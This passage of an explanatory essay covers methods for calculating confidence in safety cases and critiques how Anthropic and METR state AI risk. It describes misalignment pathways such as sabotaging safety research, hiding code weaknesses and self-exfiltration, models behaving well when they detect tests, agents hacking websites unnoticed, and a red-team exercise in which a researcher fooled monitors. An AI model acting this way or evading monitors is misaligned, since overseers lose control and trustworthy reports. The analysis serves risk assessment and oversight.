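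The rule for calculating confidence in a claim from confidence in its subclaims now depends on why the claim has several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules using three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in parent |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: each separately supports the same claim | Multiply the doubts and subtract the result from 1 | 99.7% |
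| Contained: one covers everything the others cover | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Partitioned: each covers a different part of the problem | Average them, weighted by share of the risk (here 50%, 30% and 20%) | 86.5% |
| Cumulative: each depends on the one before | Multiply, taking each as given the earlier ones (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
| Old product rule | Multiply | 61.2% |
| Old sum of doubts | Add the doubts and subtract the result from 1 | 55% |

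Similar inputs can therefore produce confidence figures from 55% to 99.7%. An assessor who wrongly treats cumulative subclaims as diverse will make a much larger error than one who misjudges a subclaim by a few percentage points.

For a diverse case, suppose an assessor is 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis, in which software examines the code without running it. If the two methods go wrong independently, multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives a 0.5% chance that both are wrong, so confidence rises to 99.5%. If static analysis catches nothing that testing misses, confidence stays at 95%.

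Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this 99.5% by the assessor's confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are diverse. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.6%, which they take as a sign that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But testing alone gives 95%, and adding a second check should not lower confidence in the claim. Multiplying this way gives the claim no support if the methods overlap. If confidence would still be 95% in that case, the overall figure should be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

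Multiplying doubts can also count an earlier belief twice. If the assessor was already 80% sure of the claim before either check, both the 95% and the 90% include that belief. Counting it once, as Bayes' rule requires, gives 97.7% confidence. The remaining doubt is 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% above.

### A cumulative case: taking an AI system offline

The seven-day claim is cumulative, because staff can't respond to an attack that nobody has detected. Barrett and colleagues made up confidence figures for the evidence and sideclaims to show how the calculation works. They came to 48% for detection, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for taking the system offline:

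0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218

This gives about 22%. Barrett and colleagues were also only 80% confident that there would be no delay between the steps, which lowered their result to 17%. Their sum-of-doubts calculation gave a result below zero, which they reported as zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example in their 2025 report and found that multiplying was the right rule, because each subclaim already assumes that the previous step worked. The new method therefore does not improve the result. The figure is low partly because the invented inputs are low, but Barrett and colleagues calculate that all seven inputs would have to be about 99.3% for the branch to reach 95%. The complete safety case has many more branches, so they expect its overall confidence could easily fall to zero under the old rules.

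A confidence of 17% doesn't mean an 83% chance of a disastrous attack, because the claim could be false without an attack happening. For example, the developer might take eight days instead of seven, and there might be no attack in that time.

These numbers are better used to compare parts of the argument. Confidence in detection is 48%, so improving only the other two steps cannot raise the whole branch above 48%. Barrett and colleagues also compared the effects of answering each of the two objections. If answering the objection about undetected attacks raised confidence in the monitoring evidence from 60% to 85%, the result would rise from 17% to 25%. On their assumptions, answering the objection about managers would raise it only to 20%. They also judged the first objection easier to investigate, so they would start there. Someone who thinks all the inputs are too pessimistic could still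 accept that order.

The calculation can't determine what to do about an attack that nobody has imagined. Under Assurance 2.0, a developer may accept a leftover doubt about monitoring only after its risk has been assessed. For a new type of attack, the assessor would have to judge the harm without knowing how the attack works. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, so that the system and the people around it can recover from an attack nobody foresaw.

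Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the inputs depend less on one person's opinion. They lacked the time and access to recruit human experts, so they ran a Delphi exercise with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave each copy a role, such as economist, and let it revise its estimate over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. The researchers then used the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters to a published template for a cyber safety case was valid. For seven of them, the estimates were between 62% and 73%. Ten repeat runs produced similar estimates, so an auditor could reproduce the figures, but agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence of accuracy.

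### What to show an executive

Barrett and colleagues advise against giving an executive the confidence figure alone. They propose a chart with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, agreement among outside experts and the calculated confidence, plus a short written explanation. Their sample chart shows low calculated confidence, which they expect would prompt the executive to ask why.

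The executive could also receive a signed statement from the person who evaluated the case, an idea Barrett and colleagues take from Bloomfield and Rushby. The evaluator would confirm that they understand the system, have looked for doubts and have identified evidence that could prove the claim wrong. The developer should also define "unacceptable risk", for example as more than a certain probability of losing more than a certain sum. Otherwise, an executive could approve a claim that means something different to the engineers.

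Barrett and colleagues recommend stating a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of no harm, because the second may encourage people to take risks. A report could avoid influencing readers through the choice of figure by showing both. They also recommend testing such displays in randomised trials with the people who will use them, but did not run a trial of their own chart.

### Counterexamples to confidence calculations

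Graydon and Holloway's 2016 study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 earlier methods. They changed the inputs in examples that the methods' creators had used, to see whether the results still made sense. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several of the failures.

A simple average of the confidence in each subclaim can obscure a weak one. If 19 subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 10%, the average is 91%, which looks good even if the system can't be safe unless the weak subclaim is true.

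The average also changes when the same material is divided differently. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If an engineer replaces the first with ten smaller subclaims, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

The third concerns an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. One method gave 90.0% confidence in safety when the assessor was 99.9% confident that the list was complete, and still gave 86.4% when the assessor's confidence in the list fell to 0.01%. Someone who thinks the list almost certainly omits a hazard should be much less confident that the system is safe than someone who thinks the list is complete.

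Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to the third example is convincing. Their method multiplies the result by confidence in the list, so it falls from 89.9% to 0.009%. They would also have rejected such an argument at the logic stage, before calculating anything.

They call the example with ten smaller subclaims contrived. If someone splits one set of tests into ten, they argue, each part should inspire less confidence than the whole. A simpler answer is to use the weights in their formula. If the ten new subclaims share the weight of the one they replace, the average stays at 72.5%.

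Bloomfield and Rushby answer the first example by saying that reviewers would notice the weak subclaim and stop. This works for a subclaim at 10%, but reviewers might accept one at 60%, and the average would then hide its weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping the old product and sum of doubts as extra checks, since a single weak subclaim sharply lowers both.

None of these answers addresses a broader complaint by Graydon and Holloway, who found that people who propose such methods usually offer an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Bloomfield and Rushby also rely on examples, so there is still no evidence that claims given 95% confidence by their method turn out true more often than claims given 80%. Engineers seem to share this scepticism. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases,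 of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

Because the logic is assessed first, many arguments never get a confidence figure. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers did not assess confidence because they found unresolved problems with the logic and the defeaters. A fictional company's safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) was also too immature for confidence figures.

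### Certus: words with defined meanings

*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) describes a language that lets assessors express confidence in words and still calculate with it. Diemert and Weber worried that a manager given a confidence figure would have no obvious reason to accept 0.93 and reject 0.92, and might take 0.93 to mean a 7% chance that the system will fail.

In Certus, an assessor describes confidence with a term such as "low", "high" or "very high". Each term stands for a fuzzy set, a range with gradual edges. "High" fully covers values from 0.6 to 0.8, and partly covers those from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9. A 2026 version has nine levels, from "reject" to "certain".

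The assessor also writes a rule for each step of the argument. Diemert and Weber's example is a car's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. One of their rules caps the confidence gained from inspecting the source code at "high", however good the inspection was. Another combines the subclaims that the system behaves well in known conditions and that it has no unknown interactions with the rest of the car. If confidence in the second subclaim is at least "high", the parent claim gets the same confidence as the first. Otherwise, it gets the lower of the two. An auditor can read this rule and object to it, and no weighted average could express it.

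Certus also grades defeaters, which are objections that give reason to doubt a claim. In the cruise-control example, answering one objection can raise confidence in a claim to "high" at most, because removing a reason for doubt provides little positive evidence. Barrett and colleagues left open whether answering an objection should raise confidence at all or only restore it to its earlier level.

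The words can still mislead an executive who treats the scale as a probability, because "high" confidence then leaves 20% to 40% doubt, which is more than many people would expect. As with intelligence lexicons, a report should print the range beside the word each time.

Diemert and Weber estimate that a safety case with about 350 parts would take 13 hours with Certus, 14 with a method using Bayesian networks, and 26 with one using Dempster–Shafer theory. They based these totals on intuitive guesses, such as five minutes for each item of evidence, so the one-hour difference between Certus and the Bayesian method means little. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) reports a case study and analyses of properties such as stability and sensitivity. Such tests can show that Certus behaves sensibly, but not that systems it rates "very high" are safer than those it rates "high".

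### Doubt about a proved bound

A claim can contain a probability of its own, and then the assessor's confidence in the argument matters as well. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, imagine a new type of aircraft with a proof that the chance of a mishap is at most one in a million per flight. An assessor is 90% confident that the proof is correct. If the proof is wrong, it gives no information about the risk, which could in principle be as high as 1. The upper limit for the first flight is therefore

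0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

or about 10%. Few people would expect a new airliner to be that dangerous, but their reasons come from test flights and earlier aircraft, not from this proof. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) contains the general version of the point: a risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard only on the condition that its main argument is correct. This matters most for very small probabilities. Even a 1% chance that the proof is wrong would outweigh a stated risk of one in a million, unless the true risk in that case was below one in 10,000.

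Safe operation reduces the worst-case risk quickly at first, because an aircraft that was certain to crash would have done so on its first flight. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the chance of one on the next flight is at most about one in 25,000 by the same worst-case reasoning, which is still 40 times the advertised risk. Bishop and colleagues note that formal approval does not take this into account, although airlines usually introduce new aircraft gradually.

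They also recommend backup arguments, which make a weaker claim with more confidence. In the deletion example, suppose an engineer argues that two separate backups keep the chance of an unrecoverable loss below one in 10,000, and the manager is 95% confident in the argument. If nothing else were known, the worst case would be just over 5%, or 20 times the break-even chance. But the agent's 300 clean runs support a weaker claim, that its scripts cause serious damage at most 1% of the time. If the manager accepts that claim, the worst case is

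0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.06%

which is low enough to approve the deletion. The backup argument makes this difference only if the new script resembles the earlier ones.

### The Nimrod safety case

A long record of safe operation can also discourage people from looking for danger. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the aircraft's safety case. QinetiQ served as an independent adviser.

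The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident.

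Calculating a confidence figure would probably not have helped, because people who already believed the aircraft was safe would have supplied the inputs. An independent adviser was not enough either. The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

One disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail, since a case that leads engineers to remove a danger rarely makes the news. But the motive behind the Nimrod failure is common. Barrett and colleagues expect AI developers to have it too, because a developer that writes a safety case wants to release its system. They propose reviews with the opposite goal of finding flaws. The safety case's writers would first challenge their own work, then colleagues from outside the team would review it, and finally outsiders would. As evidence that this can work, they cite an external review of a missile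 defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed the finding partly to the evaluators' different mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

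## How AI developers and evaluators state the risk of a model

AI developers want to find their own systems safe, so it matters how they describe risks and who checks those descriptions. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several reports on the risks of its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed parts of these reports. Both organisations explain their reasoning at length, then state the level of risk in a word or two, such as "very low".

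Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most news coverage led with the misalignment rating, which Anthropic raised from "very low" in February to "low".

### Chance, harm and the share not prevented

Mowshowitz's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which excludes honest mistakes. Under that definition, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it can influence what the model produces and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the principles Anthropic sets for the model.

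Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model it does not plan to release, lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model could deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or copy itself to computers outside the company.

Anthropic calls misalignment "known" if it has reason to think it exists, and "unknown" otherwise. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only under narrow conditions that tests could miss. For each type, Anthropic breaks the risk down in the same way:

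Risk = chance of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm not prevented

It then argues for a verbal level for most of the terms.

| Type of misalignment | Chance of occurrence | Expected harm | Prevention of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No separate level | "Somewhat likely" |
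| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate level | Low | "Likely" |

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The formula is still useful for finding the claims that matter most. For pervasive misalignment, the harm is severe by definition and prevention is only "somewhat likely", so the case for a low risk depends mainly on the words "very unlikely".

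### Reading the levels as numbers

Anthropic attaches no percentages to these claims, so readers have to supply their own. Suppose a reader borrows the US intelligence lexicon, which is not Anthropic's and which Anthropic does not claim to follow. "Very unlikely" then means 5% to 20%. The lexicon has no entry for "somewhat likely", but the reader could generously treat it as "likely", or 55% to 80%. That leaves a 20% to 45% chance that nobody prevents the harm:

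- Lowest: 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%
- Highest: 0.20 × 0.45 = 9%

This is the chance that severe, pervasive misalignment exists and its harm is not prevented, without accounting for the size of that harm. If "somewhat likely" means 45% to 55%, the range becomes roughly 2% to 11%, and few people would call an 11% chance of catastrophic harm "low".

Another reader might also accept every step of the argument but take "very unlikely" to mean one in 10,000. With the same 20% to 45% chance that prevention fails, this reader's answer would be between 0.002% and 0.0045%, which is 500 to 2,000 times smaller than the first reader's.

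Anthropic's staff probably had a probability much lower than 5% in mind, but readers cannot confirm this from the published claims. With a rough range, such as "between 0.01% and 1%", readers would know which decisions the claim could support, even if the range was only the assessors' opinion.

An assessor who used numbers would also have to state the condition attached to each term. Mowshowitz rejects the claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be prevented. He argues that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it and is therefore unlikely to have prevented the harm. The last term in the formula must therefore be conditional on earlier tests having missed the problem. If Anthropic's safeguards would stop 70% of harm in general but only 30% when earlier tests have missed the problem, the term should be the 70% that is not prevented,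 and using 30% would understate the risk by more than half.

### Four arguments for "very unlikely"

Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, each of which it grades lower than the conclusion:

- Experience with earlier models makes unknown severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely".
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models make it "somewhat unlikely".
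- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced it.
- The alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of the models' behaviour, makes it "unlikely".

Several modest arguments can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose an assessor begins with no opinion, at 50%. Taken alone, each "unlikely" argument would lower the probability to 30%, and each "somewhat unlikely" argument to 40%. These invented figures correspond to odds of 3 to 7 and 2 to 3. Together they give

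3/7 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 3/7 = 4/49

or a probability of 7.5%, which the intelligence lexicon would indeed call "very unlikely". If all four arguments rested on the same evidence, the probability would stay at about 30%.

Anthropic's arguments overlap because most depend on another of its claims, that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A model with such capabilities could reason, plan and act against its developer without the developer noticing, so its clean record would be much weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic accepts, as Mowshowitz notes, that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

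The effect can be large. Suppose the four arguments are worth nothing if the models have strong covert capabilities, so that the assessor goes back to 50%. If the chance of such capabilities is 20%, the lowest value that the lexicon allows for "unlikely", the probability of pervasive misalignment is

0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 16%

If "unlikely" means 45%, its highest value, the result is 27%, which is too high to call the conclusion "very unlikely". Anthropic may well think the chance of covert capabilities is far below 20%, which would mostly remove the problem, but readers can't tell that from the word "unlikely" alone.

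Outside events can also weaken the arguments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then became less confident in its argument based on deliberately misaligned models.

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes the alignment assessment less reliable. Anthropic considers this only a partial problem. Mowshowitz thinks it is a much larger one if the model is dangerously misaligned, since such a model has the most reason to behave well in a test. If aligned models always pass and a misaligned model would pass half the time, a pass halves the odds of misalignment. If a misaligned model would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the odds by only 5%.

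### Catching at least one attempt

For most harm inside the company, Anthropic's argument for prevention has four steps. A misaligned model would make repeated attempts, many would happen where Anthropic monitors its systems, staff would detect at least one, and they would then stop the harm. Each step depends on the one before, so Bloomfield and Rushby would call this a cumulative case.

If the four steps in the chain were equally probable, each would need a probability of 86% to 95% for the whole chain to be "likely" as the lexicon defines it.

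Repeated attempts make detection more likely. If monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. But a blind spot in the monitoring would hide all ten, and the 89% figure would then be far too high.

Mowshowitz offers a defeater from Anthropic's own record. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. A very large number of events can therefore pass unnoticed, so the number of attempts alone gives little assurance that any would be caught. This doesn't show that Anthropic would miss a model's attempt to sabotage its research, since that might happen on better-watched systems.

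### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic concludes from its claims about the eight pathways that the risk is "very low", but then says that "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low", citing increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz agrees with the change and points out that Anthropic separately rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a person secretly training a model to cause harm, as "low". The overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts, so it could not have been "very low" anyway.

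Raising a rating because of uncertainty makes sense if the rating describes expected harm. As with the aircraft whose safety proof might be wrong, doubt about the argument can add more to the overall risk than the figure the argument supports. If an assessor is 90% confident in an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, and thinks the chance would be 1% if the argument were wrong, the overall chance is about 0.11%, eleven times the argument's figure. But a reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic has found signs of greater danger or has become less sure of its evidence. The difference matters because better tests might resolve the uncertainty but would not make a dangerous model safer.

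The earlier reports used almost the same phrase for three rather different situations. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models of summer 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) used nearly identical words for a newer model. Anthropic later assessed Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model.

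| Assessment | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Later in 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" |

Anthropic reported that the risk rose with Mythos Preview but kept the same label. It added a few words to indicate the increase, which a reader comparing only the labels would miss. Numbers would have shown the increase directly. If "very low" covers everything from 0.01% to 0.1%, for instance, a developer could publish the same rating while the risk grew tenfold.

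### What Anthropic does define

The summary of the February report gives each kind of risk a rating but no percentage. Anthropic does explain some of its terms by example. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

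These examples are closer to argument strength than to probability, because they show which circumstances support which judgement. An auditor can find out how much oversight a model has and see which example the company resembles more, but cannot learn from the examples how much less likely sabotage is in the first case than in the second.

Anthropic also gives a figure for the size of the harm. It focuses on sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and suggests a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. The absolute effect depends on the starting point. A 50% increase would raise a 2% chance of catastrophe to 3%, but a 0.02% chance to only 0.03%. The figure makes threats easier to compare without committing Anthropic to an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

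Whoever rates a risk also has to state whose risk the rating describes. Anthropic assesses both marginal risk, which is the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which is the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. If criminals could get the same help from any of five companies' models, each company could truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make little difference, even if the five together posed a serious danger. A reader who mistook a marginal risk for an absolute one would be misled whether the rating was a word or a percentage.

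### Safeguards that were not running

The Next Web considered the misalignment rating less serious than the same document's disclosure about biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones, to stop its models from helping anyone make such weapons. It introduced them in May 2025, but they did not run on 133 million chats with contractors until April 2026.

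Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" in February 2026, during that gap. It listed real-time classifiers among the protections for its most capable models, so part of its argument relied on classifiers that were missing from a large number of conversations. The rating may still have been right, since contractors are a limited group and Anthropic had other safeguards.

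Because Anthropic had described its safeguards, readers could later see which part of its argument the disclosure weakened. A percentage would not have shown this, even though a figure of "0.1%" written in February would have depended on the same belief about the classifiers.

### Right conclusions with weak support

METR has several times agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while criticising the case for it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades the reasoning behind each major claim separately from the information provided, and states whether METR agrees. METR marks a problem as "critical" only if it makes the reviewers significantly disagree with the main conclusion.

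Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first claim and "mostly" agreed with the other two.

To look for signs of bad intentions, Anthropic relied partly on reading what the model wrote while it worked. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory act on misaligned reasoning that was more like instinct, without spelling it out. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in Anthropic's conclusion, but METR still thought such behaviour unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

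METR's list of objections was more useful to Anthropic than a rival probability would have been. If METR had answered Anthropic's "very low" with "0.3%", Anthropic would not have known what to change. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the totals do not show exactly how many Anthropic resolved, but METR confirms that the company dealt with many of the earlier ones.

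METR's own wording was loose, however. In its summary, it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the two models was "low". In the body of the review, it agreed that the risk from using Opus 4 inside the company was "very low", but then said Anthropic's key conclusion was that the risk was "low". Less than a year later, news outlets ran headlines about the difference between those two labels.

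METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of automated research in May and found a wider gap between the conclusion and the evidence. The assessment covered the risk that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between nations, or that AI systems with dangerous goals get out of control. Anthropic rated this risk "very low", but METR found that the evidence did not adequately support that rating.

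Much of the criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

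METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of public reports, because a company that had automated its research might prefer not to announce it.

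The survey's numbers were part of the problem in this case, because "none of 20 staff" looks more solid than "we doubt it". By the 3/n rule, even a properly random survey with that result would be consistent with up to about 15% of all staff disagreeing. It also wouldn't show whether the staff were right.

### Later reviews, and how free they were

METR examined two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of it and described their review as relatively lightweight. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

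Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but did not alter their conclusions. The veto still matters to a reader because an evaluator who knows that a company can block publication may choose milder words. A change from "unlikely" to "somewhat unlikely" is an easy concession that nobody outside could detect, and it is less conspicuous than a change from 1% to 5%.

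METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July. These judgements are consistent because a warning threshold should come well before a catastrophe. However, a reader who saw only "low" would miss the judgement that might require action.

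Four days later, in a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote that it was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development. US intelligence analysts are not allowed to put confidence and likelihood in one sentence like this. The reader can't tell whether METR would have said 5% or 40%, or whether "uncertain" means it had too little evidence to choose between them. METR ran these tests in September, before finishing a separate assessment that drew on far more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view.

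### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) compared Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control.

In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes an exercise in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they would for a model that has to write down its plans. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

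This is a chain of attack and reply like those that Dung's rule handles. The claim is that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. The researcher's success defeats that claim, and the point about written notes defeats the researcher's objection. The conclusion holds only as long as models need to write their plans down, so readers can check whether the next generation still needs to, which they would not have known to do from "very hard for current models" alone.

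Turning the exercise into a probability would be difficult. One skilled person succeeded in one company, with knowledge and time that a model might not have. The result shows that a weakness exists, but there is no set of attempts from which to calculate a success rate. METR could ask several experts how likely a current model is to exploit the weakness within a year and publish the range of their answers. The range would still be a judgment rather than a measurement, but it would show readers whether "very hard" meant 5% or 0.01%, and how far the experts disagreed.

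### Calculating a risk from its parts

Quantitative risk models are an attempt to do better where there is more to count. An assessor chooses a scenario, divides it into parts, estimates each part without AI and then estimates how access to a certain AI model would change it. For a type of cyberattack, a simple model is

Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

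The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Without the AI model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $52 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage rises by a factor of 2.6. Describing each change as "slight" or "moderate" would make this hard to see. The table also shows where protection would do the most good. If better defences kept the chance of success at 4%, expected damage with the AI model would fall to about $35 million.

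Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, independently of the others, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of four. If the same optimistic expert supplied all four, and each was half the true value, the true damage would be 16 times the estimate. Modellers therefore usually give each factor a range and run thousands of simulations to get a range for the result. This range reflects the uncertainty the experts stated, but not any scenario they left out.

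In 2025 SaferAI, a research group in France, built nine risk models of this general kind for cyberattacks. Experts and simulated experts estimated how an AI model's scores on hacking tests would affect each factor. These estimates are the hardest part to check. Although police and insurers have records of attackers and losses, nobody has long experience of how a ten-point rise in a test score changes what criminals achieve.

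There is even less data on misalignment. An assessor could estimate Anthropic's three factors and multiply them, but would have no past cases of severe pervasive misalignment to base the first estimate on. The result would mostly be useful for comparing assumptions, as Barrett and colleagues did with their seven-day claim.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to estimate the probability and severity of harm in words, numbers or both. They can use a label such as "moderate", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or a percentage range paired with a sum of money. A developer can therefore meet this requirement with words that two readers would interpret as estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

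### Judgements that outsiders cannot inspect

Much of Anthropic's case rests on its staff's experience with their own models. As an outsider, Mowshowitz found the claims about misaligned experimental models and about training hard to evaluate, and he thought the arguments on context-dependent misalignment amounted to little more than Anthropic's experience suggesting that the risk was low. He largely believed the conclusion anyway, but a critic who trusted Anthropic's judgement less would have had little to examine.

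Asking the same staff for a percentage would make their opinion clearer but wouldn't show what it was based on. The percentage would be most useful once they had also made forecasts that someone could score, such as how many serious incidents an audit of the past six months would find, or how likely outside testers were to defeat a safeguard. A good record on such forecasts would be some reason to trust their judgement, but it wouldn't prove that they can judge the risk of a catastrophe.

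In its first review, METR asked Anthropic to state which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if they were wrong. Readers could then concentrate on those pieces, and anyone who later found a fault in the evidence would know at once whether it affected the conclusion.

Anthropic claims that its list of eight pathways is sufficient, but Mowshowitz disagrees. He argues that a developer that lists dangers and then explains how it has dealt with each one has not tested itself against anything unexpected. The events at OpenAI involved a good deal of incidental harm from agents pursuing other aims, while Anthropic's list concentrates on intentional harm. Assigning a probability to each pathway would not uncover dangers missing from the list.

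Reviewers also lack an agreed standard for how good a safety argument must be. METR defines a critical problem as one that would change the reviewers' minds about the conclusion. Reviewers with different opinions about AI could therefore grade the same flaw differently, because one who already thinks the model is harmless will find few flaws critical. In May, METR avoided part of this problem by judging the rating separately from the support for it, accepting the rating but rejecting the support.

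An executive or regulator must then deal with a case in which reviewers believe the developer's conclusion but reject the argument for it. Stating the risk as 0.05% instead of "very low" would not settle whether the developer may proceed. Somebody has to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, how strong the supporting argument must be, and whether evidence gathered after the release can make up for weaknesses in that argument.

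## How a risk judgement becomes permission or refusal

A company needs a rule for how much risk is acceptable before a request arrives. Otherwise, the person who wants the action can argue for whatever limit would allow it. The rule can compare a probability with a limit, or it can depend on which arguments remain undefeated.

### The break-even probability

Suppose an action brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss L if it goes badly, while refusing it brings neither. If p is the chance of the loss, the average result of permitting the action is

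(1 − p) × B − p × L

Permission pays on average when this is above zero, which means

p < B / (B + L)

For the deletion request, the limit is 500/200,500, or about 0.25%. In this rule, "risk" means probability multiplied by severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this sense entered risk analysis in 1975 with the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power.

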